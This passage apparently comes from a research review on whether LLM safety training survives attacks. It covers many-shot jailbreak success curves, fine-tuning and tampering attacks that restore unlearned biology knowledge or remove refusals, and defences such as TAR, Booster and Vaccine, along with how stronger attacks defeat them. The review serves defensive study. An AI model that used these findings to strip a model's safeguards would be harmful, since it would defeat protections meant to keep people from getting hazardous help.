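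The attack success rate sometimes stops rising as examples are added. In tests with 32 to 256 examples, Chen and colleagues found that the rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 64. Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of each model's context window because many models deteriorated there. A model that can no longer follow a very long prompt may comply less often without being any safer.

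Success over repeated attempts at the same request also follows a power law, which *Best of N Jailbreaking* uses to forecast success rates from a tenth as many samples.

Newer models may have different curves. With 256 examples, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, far below those of Claude 2.0 with 205 examples. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), plain harmful examples never succeeded against GPT-5.4, though the same content in a different format succeeded 58% of the time. That test used only a few examples, however, and Claude 2.0's attack success rate was also close to zero with four. A tester would need the probabilities of harmful replies at several prompt lengths to tell a flat curve from a high one, and companies that offer models only through an online service don't always reveal them. A filter or an added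 warning can also change the outcome abruptly, so a curve measured on the bare model may not apply to the product.

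## Whether one test predicts failure under another

Using short prompts to predict the effect of a longer one involves a single kind of attack at different sizes. Developers also need to use results from one kind of attack to predict the effect of another, because people will keep inventing prompts that nobody has tested. Che and colleagues studied whether tests that change a model's weights or activations can substitute for tests with those unknown prompts.

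### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran their main experiment on 65 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. They saved eight versions during each method's training and added one model that other researchers had released. The safety behaviour they studied was missing knowledge rather than refusal. They targeted biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

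Five of the eleven attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- one perturbed its embeddings and one its activations
- one pruned it, setting the least important 15% of the weights to zero
- one fine-tuned it on benign text
- two fine-tuned it to bring the knowledge back, either with LoRA or by training all the weights

The table shows the WMDP-Bio score of each method's best version, judged by how much hazardous knowledge it lost and how much general ability it kept.

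| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
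| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Pullback and project | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tamper attack resistance held up best, but its models could barely converse, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers compared with 0.78 for the original model.

A single training step on 64 examples raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. The single-step result is therefore the best evidence of how little training it takes to recover the knowledge.

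They then applied principal component analysis to the 65 models' responses to the eleven attacks, to find the combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation between models. Three components explained 89% of it. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, any three components would have explained about 27%. But they don't appear to have put the attacks on a common scale, so the attacks with the widest range of results count most. These were probably the two fine-tuning attacks designed to restore the knowledge, which the first component separates from all the others. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that a model's response to fine-tuning predicts its response to prompts.

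### Correlation and bounds

A test can be useful because its results rise and fall with those of another attack, or because its results are never lower than the other attack's. A test can have either property without the other.

| Model | New prompt attack | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 40 |

Test A's results correlate perfectly with the new attack's, so they rank the models correctly, but they underestimate the damage by half every time. Test B's results have zero correlation with the new attack's and don't show which model is safest. However, they never underestimate the damage, so a developer who rejects every model that does badly on Test B won't release one that the new attack can break, though in this case that means rejecting all three.

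Che and colleagues found that the success of embedding and activation perturbations, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with the success of the best of five prompt attacks. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks were more useful for estimating the most that a prompt attack could recover. The stronger of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models.

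That bound was very loose. For the models in the table of unlearning methods, the best prompt attack recovered between 1 and 14 points and the best tampering attack between 8 and 47. With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered 2 points and the best tampering attack 40. The 40 is the relevant figure if anyone can download the weights, because an attacker can then fine-tune the model, but it would be a poor estimate of the risk if people can reach the model only through prompts.

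The UK AI Security Institute also tested the models with a private prompt attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. The stronger fine-tuning attack matched or beat it in 60 of 65 models. Because the prompt attack did better in the other five, the bound is only a pattern in the results so far, not a guarantee like those from randomized smoothing, and a stronger prompt attack could exceed it more often. The correlations were weaker than before, though the results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with those of the private attack.

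Predictions across tasks were weaker still. Che and colleagues gave the models a different test of dangerous biology knowledge and adjusted for their pre-attack WMDP-Bio scores. After that adjustment, most tampering results were poor predictors of performance on the second test. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

### The value of adding tampering tests

Che and colleagues used linear regressions to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do from the results of attacks already tried. They fitted each regression with one unlearning method left out, then predicted the results for that method's models. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed. The share of variation explained (the squared correlation) therefore rose from about 59%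 to 69%.

The comparison favours tampering because it sets the best four prompt attacks against the best four attacks of any kind. The six prompt attacks, including the private one, form 15 possible groups of four. All twelve attacks form 495 groups, including those 15, so the second result can't be lower than the first. Picking the best of so many groups would probably produce some gain even if tampering attacks added no information.

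A similar problem affects the finding that the five most accurate groups of three attacks each included a tampering attack. Of the 220 possible groups, 200 include at least one, so five groups picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time. Adding tampering attacks also didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack, as opposed to the worst one.

Che and colleagues argue that their figures probably understate the value of tampering tests. Their two strongest prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so results from one already predicted results from the other well. A future attack may be less like the known ones, in which case known prompt attacks would predict it less well and tampering tests could add more information. That is plausible, but the 0.83 figure may not hold for such an attack either.

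The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because the eight versions saved during one training run are much alike and all 65 models share the same starting point. With 65 independent models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.24 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If each of the eight methods counts as one data point, it would need to reach about 0.71. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

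### The same tests on refusal

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the best prompt attack. With nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

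The bound did better, as the stronger fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on all eight models trained to refuse. It did not do so on the model trained to comply, which had little refusal left to remove.

The pattern reversed for a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models. Tampering results correlated with this attack's success rate but usually didn't exceed it. A developer who treated fine-tuning as the worst case would therefore have underestimated the attack, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

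### Similar training data

All of these tests require someone to attack the model first. A measurement taken beforehand could help a developer choose a model or reject a risky dataset, but there is little evidence that such measurements work. VISAGE has been tested as a predictor of fine-tuning damage on only two models, and the Overlap Score can be computed only after fine-tuning, from the resulting weights.

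One possible predictor of failure is the similarity between the data used for safety training and the data used for later fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025, published at ACL 2026). They measured similarity by the angle between a model's activations at the end of safety examples and at the end of fine-tuning examples. From 7,774 safety examples, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar to a given fine-tuning dataset, an equal number of the least similar, and a random set for comparison.

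They then gave Llama-2 base models instruction and safety training with each selection, and afterwards fine-tuned them on four datasets, two harmful and two benign. They measured the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier marked as unsafe. The table shows the results for safety training with 5,000 examples and no added defence.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
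|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-style instructions | 74.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| General instructions | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

Across both sizes of safety dataset, training on the least similar data gave the safer model in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average gap was 4.8 percentage points. Hsiung and colleagues highlight a gap of up to 10.33 points and don't report a correlation coefficient.

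Much of the gap in the larger model existed before fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the 13-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning gave unsafe replies to 16.7% of requests when trained on the most similar data and 10.3% when trained on the least similar. This 6.3-point gap is larger than the average gap of 5.5 points after fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter models are a cleaner comparison because they started almost level. Their average gap after fine-tuning was only 2 to 3 points. The reported rates move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test requests, so a three-point gap is about nine replies.

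The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. In seven of eight cases, training on all 7,774 examples, including the most similar ones, gave a safer model than training on only the 5,000 least similar. Measuring similarity also requires access to the safety data, which few developers publish. A company that offers fine-tuning of its own models could measure it, but on this evidence low similarity would be a weak reason to approve a dataset.

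*DataShield* (2026) scores each benign fine-tuning example by how far it shifts a model's activations in a "compliance direction". Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave higher attack success rates than fine-tuning on examples picked by competing methods, for three models and two datasets. Like the risk scores of Wang and colleagues, these scores rank the data for one model, so they can't show which of two models would lose its refusals first.

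### The kind of refusal a model learns

How a model's learned refusals are worded may affect how long it keeps them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are easy to learn but also easy to overwrite, because they differ from the model's usual language and barely depend on the request. They compared stock refusals with replies written for each request to explain why it is harmful.

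Their predictor is the original model's perplexity on the safety-trained model's replies. High perplexity means the original model would have been unlikely to write them. The outcome is the rise in a harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, after further training on 10,000 benign instructions. They tested several kinds of safety reply on three base models, each with a different set of harmful requests, and repeated every run three times.

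Within each of the three settings, the correlation between perplexity and lost safety was between 0.49 and 0.67, so perplexity explained 24% to 45% of the variation. Pooling all the results lowered the correlation to 0.28, or about 8% of the variation. Perplexity may therefore help in choosing between kinds of safety reply for one model, but it is little help in predicting which model will stay safe longer.

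Even the correlation within each setting is hard to interpret, because a model that starts out unsafe has less safety to lose. The harmfulness score of one version of Llama-3-8B rose only from 3.98 to 4.13, because the model was already giving harmful replies before the benign training. Zhang and colleagues publish averages for nine kinds of safety reply in each setting. In these averages, the starting score has a correlation of about −0.9 with the rise in harmfulness for Qwen and Llama and about −0.5 for Mistral. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the rise is the final score minus the starting score. Even so, perplexity should be tested on models that begin equally safe.

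The advantage of explanatory replies is clearer in the final scores. After the benign training, models that had learned these replies scored 3.24, 3.67 and 3.34 in the three settings, compared with 3.85, 4.31 and 4.07 for models that had learned stock refusals. All the models had still lost much of their safety.

### Which requests get through

A measurement on the intact model might also predict which harmful requests a fine-tuned model will answer. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes they had trained on the original models and read just before the reply begins. They measured how often a probe gave a higher harmfulness score to a request the fine-tuned model still refused than to one it answered. Guessing would give 50%.

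The median for each model was between 45% and 68% on the original model's activations, and between 70% and 96% on the fine-tuned model's. So most of the requests that got through had not had borderline probe scores before fine-tuning. This means one obvious measurement of the intact model predicted failure poorly. It doesn't rule out refusal margins as a predictor, because the probe's score is not the same as a refusal margin.

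The same probes predicted the rise in harmful compliance well when measured after fine-tuning. Across 138 fine-tuned models, harmful compliance tended to rise more when less of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained (rank correlation −0.87). Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.93. A company that fine-tunes one model many times could use the probes instead of generating and judging hundreds of replies for each version.

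The same amount of remaining separation did not indicate the same rise in harmful compliance in every model. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals kept 57% to 76% of their original separation, although their harmful compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50%, yet their compliance had risen by no more than 8 points. A cut-off set on Gemma would therefore have passed all of those Qwen models.

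### Safety scores and capability

A predictor can only be as good as the score it is tested against, and two scores can disagree about the same models. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model classifier flagged as harmful 92.5% of the replies from an uncensored model and 44.6% of those from a model trained on stock refusals. The StrongREJECT scores for these models were 0.261 and 0.290, so the safety training halved harm according to the classifier but slightly increased it according to StrongREJECT.

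Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that safety scores need to be read alongside what the model can still do. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benign datasets, using four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset. They tested every model after each of five passes through the data, for 400 tests in all. Each test used 1,840 harmful requests and measured the coherence of the replies. For four of the datasets, they also measured accuracy on the new task.

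Some apparent losses of safety were losses of coherence. After Qwen-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, Llama Guard marked 48.7% of the most accurate version's replies as harmful, up from 27.0% before training. But models trained on this dataset often answered harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies as unsafe. The harmful share tended to rise with the perplexity of the replies, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't report a correlation. A local measure that predicted these scores might only be predicting which models would become incoherent.

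A fine-tuned model can also look safe when it has learned very little. Fine-tuning raised Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 45.9% to 68.5%, with harmful replies at 6.9% afterwards. The safest setting of a defence called SafeLoRA lowered harmful replies to 2.5%, but accuracy was only 49.7%. Another setting gave 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy. Comparing only the safety scores would favour the first setting, which lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

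The conclusions also depended on the timing of the test and the choice of requests. Harmful replies usually became more common during the first or second pass through the training data and then less common, so a short run may stop near the worst point. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A local measure could therefore correlate with later failure in one test but not in another.

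### No broad test of gradients or sharpness

No published study appears to measure gradient norm or sharpness in many intact models and correlate it with their later loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues come closest. They found that extra safety training made a model about a hundred times flatter without protecting its refusals from benign fine-tuning, but they studied only two model families, too few to calculate a useful correlation.

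Zhang and colleagues report gradient norms for four kinds of reply that a model might be trained to give to harmful requests. They measured the norms in the output layer of one Llama-3-8B model, using four requests, before any training on those replies.

| Training reply | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
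| Reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The gradient norm was eight times as large for the stock refusals, which later proved less durable, as for the replies written for each request. But these gradients measure how strongly training would pull the model towards a new reply, not how stable that reply is once the model has learned it. The norm also falls as the loss falls, so it may show little more than that stock refusals are unfamiliar to the model.

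Kalra and colleagues developed a sharpness measure that needs little enough compute to use on large models, so limited compute no longer explains why nobody has done the larger study. They have already used a version of the measure to choose how much pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning so that a model keeps its earlier abilities.

Finding enough models is the harder requirement. A study would need about 29 independent models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five, and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. Dozens of versions of one Llama model wouldn't count as independent. The study would also need an outcome that varies between models, such as the number of harmful examples each one withstands. The local measure would have to predict failure better than the refusal rate or refusal margin measured before the attack, since saturation alone can make a gradient small.

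## Training models to be locally stable

A correlation across models can't show that local stability causes robustness, because flatter models may also differ in size, training data or refusal margin. Training a model to be more locally stable is a more direct test. If local stability protects refusal from finite perturbations, this training should help refusal survive fine-tuning.

A negative result would be easier to interpret than a positive one. If a model becomes stable under small changes but still stops refusing under a larger one, local stability was not enough to keep it refusing. If the model stays safe under the larger change, the extra training may have helped in some other way, such as by widening its refusal margins or making it too incompetent to give useful harmful answers.

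### Averaging over random noise

Chen and colleagues, who mapped the basins of Qwen2.5-7B, propose training under Gaussian weight noise. At each update, their optimiser adds a fresh random number to every weight, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies it to the original ones. This lowers the average loss in the surrounding region instead of the loss at a single point. For noise with a small standard deviation σ, the average is approximately

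L(θ) + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures along all n axes)

The sum of the curvatures can hide a few dangerous directions. Suppose a network has 127 million weights and an average curvature of 0.001 (an invented figure), so the sum is 127,000. Making every direction 1% flatter would lower the sum by 1,270. The optimiser would gain less by completely flattening one direction with a curvature of 1,000, even though that is the direction an attacker would choose.

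Chen and colleagues tested the optimiser on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They pretrained it under noise with σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca's general instructions. The noise widened the basin, and the model lost less of its earlier ability during fine-tuning than models trained with the ordinary method, sharpness-aware minimization, or a form of dropout. Training was slower at first but largely caught up.

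This is evidence that stability under random noise can reduce forgetting, but it is little evidence about refusal, because the model had no safety training and the fine-tuning data were benign. Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should do more damage than benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. But improving one ability doesn't protect another, and benign fine-tuning has weakened refusal in much larger models that probably never left their basins.

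Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to refusal. They first give a model ordinary safety training, then refine it with a few zeroth-order updates, which use only values of the loss and no calculated gradient. Each update draws a random direction v, measures the loss a short distance β away on either side, and estimates the gradient as

g = [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

The average of g over many random directions is the gradient of the loss averaged over noise of size β, so the method has the same objective as training under noise. Liu and colleagues also limit the updates to the layers where noise or rounding raises the safety loss most.

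The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with HarmBench requests, according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Perturbation | Original model | After 100 steps of safety training | After zeroth-order refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
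| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. Under perturbation, it lowered compliance by 5 to 12 points, and the refinement lowered it by at most another 2.3 points. Judging by the rates, the test probably had about 300 requests, so a gain of 1.3 points is about four replies. In a separate experiment that refined the whole model, compliance fell to 6.7% when the model ran with 4-bit weights, so refining only the sensitive layers didn't always help.

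The refinement probably has some effect of its own. Liu and colleagues compared 110 steps of ordinary safety training with 100 such steps followed by 10 zeroth-order ones, and the model given the zeroth-order steps complied less often under every kind of perturbation. The refinement took only two and a half minutes. However, their main experiments test only rounding and random noise, which closely resemble the perturbations used in the refinement. They also prove that one refinement step can narrow the gap between the loss at the current weights and the average loss under noise, but the theorem does not cover the worst direction.

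### Training against one small attack

Other defences choose the perturbation for the damage it does. Booster, as Hossain and colleagues describe it, reduces how much a model would learn from a single step of harmful fine-tuning. Let h(θ) be the loss on harmful replies, which is low when the model readily produces them. If the simulated step has length α and follows the gradient, Booster adds a penalty of

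λ [h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h/‖∇h‖)]

to the loss for safety training. For a short step, the term in brackets is about α‖∇h‖, so Booster is close to a penalty on a gradient norm.

This gradient norm is more informative than that of the refusal loss. In the single-decision model, with refusal probability p and margin m, the loss for complying is h = −ln(1 − p), and its slope along the margin is p. This slope is close to 1 in a model that almost always refuses, so saturation doesn't hide the model's fragility. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, B was more fragile, but its refusal loss had a smaller gradient norm because B was more confident. The gradient norm of h is 0.9 for A and 20 for B, which correctly ranks B as more fragile.

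The penalty is still local, because it covers only one short step. Suppose that an attack which moves the weights a distance s leaves a margin of

m(s) = 6.9 − 2s − s²

The margin reaches zero at s = 1.8. If a defence removes the initial slope entirely, the margin becomes 6.9 − s², which reaches zero at s = 2.6. The first step of the attack now looks almost harmless, but the distance to failure has grown by only 45%.

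To check their version of Booster, Hossain and colleagues ran a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B. After the attack, the model's StrongREJECT score was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it, so the defence can work when the attack is weak.

Vaccine perturbs a model's internal representations instead of its weights. During safety training, it adds perturbations chosen to disrupt safe behaviour, and the model learns to behave safely despite them. The idea is that later harmful fine-tuning will shift the representations in a similar way. Its successor, T-Vaccine, perturbs only particular layers.

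*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared Vaccine with plain LoRA training on benign instructions. Vaccine lowered the share of harmful replies from 25.5% to 21.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 19.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 21.4% to 16.7% in Llama-2-7B. The safety gain in Llama-3.1-8B was small compared with the loss in mathematics, where Vaccine cut the model's score from 72.4 to 39.5.

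Latent adversarial training puts a strict bound on the perturbation. It solves

minimise over θ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, a + δ) ]

where a is the activations at some layer and L is the loss for safe behaviour. At each update, a search finds the damaging change δ within the bound, and training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite it. If the search works, this directly improves the model's resistance to small attacks on its activations.

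That resistance did not carry over to fine-tuning. After Hossain and colleagues attacked a published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had received this training, it refused about as rarely as the undefended model. Che and colleagues similarly found that adding adversarial training to random misdirection did not reduce how much hazardous knowledge their best tampering attack recovered.

### Raising VISAGE after fine-tuning

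Bach and colleagues try to restore refusal after benign fine-tuning has weakened it. Their method raises the loss on harmful text while limiting the damage to useful abilities. It changes the weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

Here ∇L_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful text, and H is the curvature of the loss on useful text. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the change small in directions where useful abilities are sensitive to it.

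Suppose a model has two weights, and increasing either one raises the harmful loss at the same rate. The curvature of the useful loss is 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The formula increases the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. Increasing both by about 0.5 would raise the harmful loss just as much, but it would do about 25 times as much damage to useful abilities. In practice, Bach and colleagues approximate H from a short series of gradients and change only the LoRA weights.

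The method reduced harmful replies to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 0% in Llama-2-7B, and it had little effect on most other abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also greatly increased VISAGE, the average safety of randomly perturbed copies:

| Qwen2.5-7B after benign fine-tuning | VISAGE |
|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA, which protects safety features during fine-tuning | 32.1 |
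| Curvature-aware restoration | 56.1 |

Part of this increase may reflect fewer harmful replies at the centre of the scan, since VISAGE measures average depth better than width. The plain LoRA model gave harmful replies to about a quarter of requests even without added noise.

Bach and colleagues don't repeat harmful fine-tuning on the restored models, so they don't test whether a higher VISAGE score protects against it. They test another finite perturbation, in which the attacker supplies the first four tokens of a compliant reply. The restored Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 63.0% of these requests, compared with 78.4% for the plain LoRA model and 47.4% for the original model before any fine-tuning. Restoration had brought the rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests almost back to its original level, but under this attack it reversed only about half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

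### Simulating a whole attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains against finite perturbations from the start. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, measure how unsafe the attacked model has become, and adjust the original weights to make that outcome safer. If the attack displaces the weights by Δ, one update is

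θ ← θ − η [λ∇L_safe(θ + Δ) + ∇L_useful(θ)]

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight of safety against usefulness. The safety gradient comes from the attacked weights, but TAR applies it to the original ones. This treats Δ as a constant, although a change to the original weights would also change the path of the attack. Calculating that dependence exactly would take too much computation. To save more, TAR measures safety at many points along a single simulated attack instead of running a separate attack of each length.

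Early versions of the method showed how training can improve local stability without producing lasting resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss. The loss became extremely high for the first few steps of the attack but stayed low at later steps, so a test covering only the first few steps would have missed the weakness. They then trained the model to remain maximally uncertain about the next token of hazardous text throughout the attack, and after enough training the simulated attacker failed at every step.

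TAR is much better at blocking access to hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusal. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology test, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues measured an average attack success rate on HarmBench of 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, across five attacks.

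Both versions lost ability. The model protected against biology attacks scored 54.7% on questions in other subjects, down from 67.3%. The refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Where TAR held off an attack on hazardous knowledge, the attacked model had usually lost much of its other knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. However, it means that TAR doesn't create a wide region in which the model stays both safe and competent. Someone with an honest purpose could also ruin the model by fine-tuning it on data that happened to contain hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean economics text didn't cause this damage, and it raised the economics score by 5 points and the biology score by only 2.

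A defence may perform worse in other people's tests than in its developers' own. *Representation Noising* (2024) trains a model's representations of harmful text to look like random noise, and reports significant resistance across all the attacks in its experiments. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a Llama-2-7B model with this defence had an average attack success rate of 74.5%, slightly above the 72.5% of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two base models differ, so this doesn't prove that the defence had no effect, but the defended model had clearly lost most of its refusals.

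### Stronger attacks on defended models

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters, using the settings each defence's developers recommend. They then searched for the strongest attack on each defended model, as they had for the undefended ones. Booster and three other defences left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

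T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to below 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten options, and their harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Hossain and colleagues point out that T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness after fine-tuning on a new task, so they may not have intended the model to work well before fine-tuning.

The version of TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues released did better than the copies Hossain and colleagues trained. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. These results are the clearest sign in these tests that training can make refusal last longer. But before any attack, the released model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended one. Some of that loss came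 from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score to only 24%.

Defenders can reply that these attacks are stronger than the ones their methods were designed to stop. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps, and say that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that several defences assume weaker attackers, so they also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. They tuned the settings of Booster and of a second implementation of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the most damaging version of the attack.

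Both defences worked against the weakened attack. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82, so even the Qwen model that had scored 0.07 was about as harmful as an undefended model given the same attack.

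Whether the defenders' reply succeeds depends on who controls the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can limit the number of steps and filter the data, so an attack with 2% harmful examples is realistic and Booster might be worth using. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like on only harmful examples, so the full-strength result is the relevant one for open-weight models.

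Attackers can also avoid fine-tuning altogether. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such attacks on models trained with TAR or with SEAM, a defence meant to make a model break down under harmful fine-tuning. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The upper figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of an attack succeeded, which favours the attacker. Even so, resistance to one kind of finite perturbation evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

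### How far protection extends beyond training

TAR's protection of hazardous knowledge outlasted the simulated attacks used in training. Those attacks ran for only 64 steps, but the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in nearly every test. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. Protection lasted longer in the versions trained against longer attacks.

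Beyond 500 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the attacker's training data. Tamirisa and colleagues initially missed this because a software fault made their tests reuse data orders from training. Outside researchers noticed the variation, and five repeated attacks confirmed it after the fault was corrected. Outside testing has also weakened claims across the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in other teams' tests is several hundred.

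Protection extended less well to new kinds of attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues left a two-stage attack out of training, a 500-step version of it raised the biology score to 58.7%, about three quarters of the way from random guessing to the undefended model's score. Including a 64-step version in training brought the score down to 29.7%. TAR was also less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and against learning rates not used in training. Kuo and colleagues also added one of their own attacks to safety training, but this helped less, reducing attack success rates by 10% to 20%.

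These results suggest that the kind of attack used in training may matter more than its length. But the evidence on length concerns hazardous knowledge, and TAR protected refusal far less well. The two versions of TAR also used different losses, one to make the model uncertain about hazardous text and the other to make it prefer refusals to harmful replies. We therefore can't assume that refusal would also survive attacks eight times as long as those in training.

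An experiment on refusal could settle how far protection extends beyond the attacks simulated in training. Researchers would train copies of one chat model against simulated attacks of 1, 8, 64 and 512 steps, and give a control copy the same amount of ordinary safety training. A separate team would then look for the shortest attack that removes each copy's refusals without ruining its other abilities. If that attack is about as long as the simulated one, protection ends near the length used in training. If it is several times as long, by the same factor in every copy, protection extends further in proportion to that length. If all the copies fail at the same point as the control, simulating attacks adds no protection beyond ordinary safety training. The team would need to repeat each attack with several data orders and include kinds of attack that weren't used in training any copy.

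The existing tests of Booster differ too much in attack strength to show where its protection of Qwen3-8B fails. At the batch size that Hossain and colleagues use, the weakened attack exposes the model to about 20 harmful examples, while the strong one can expose it to more than 16,000, counting repeats.
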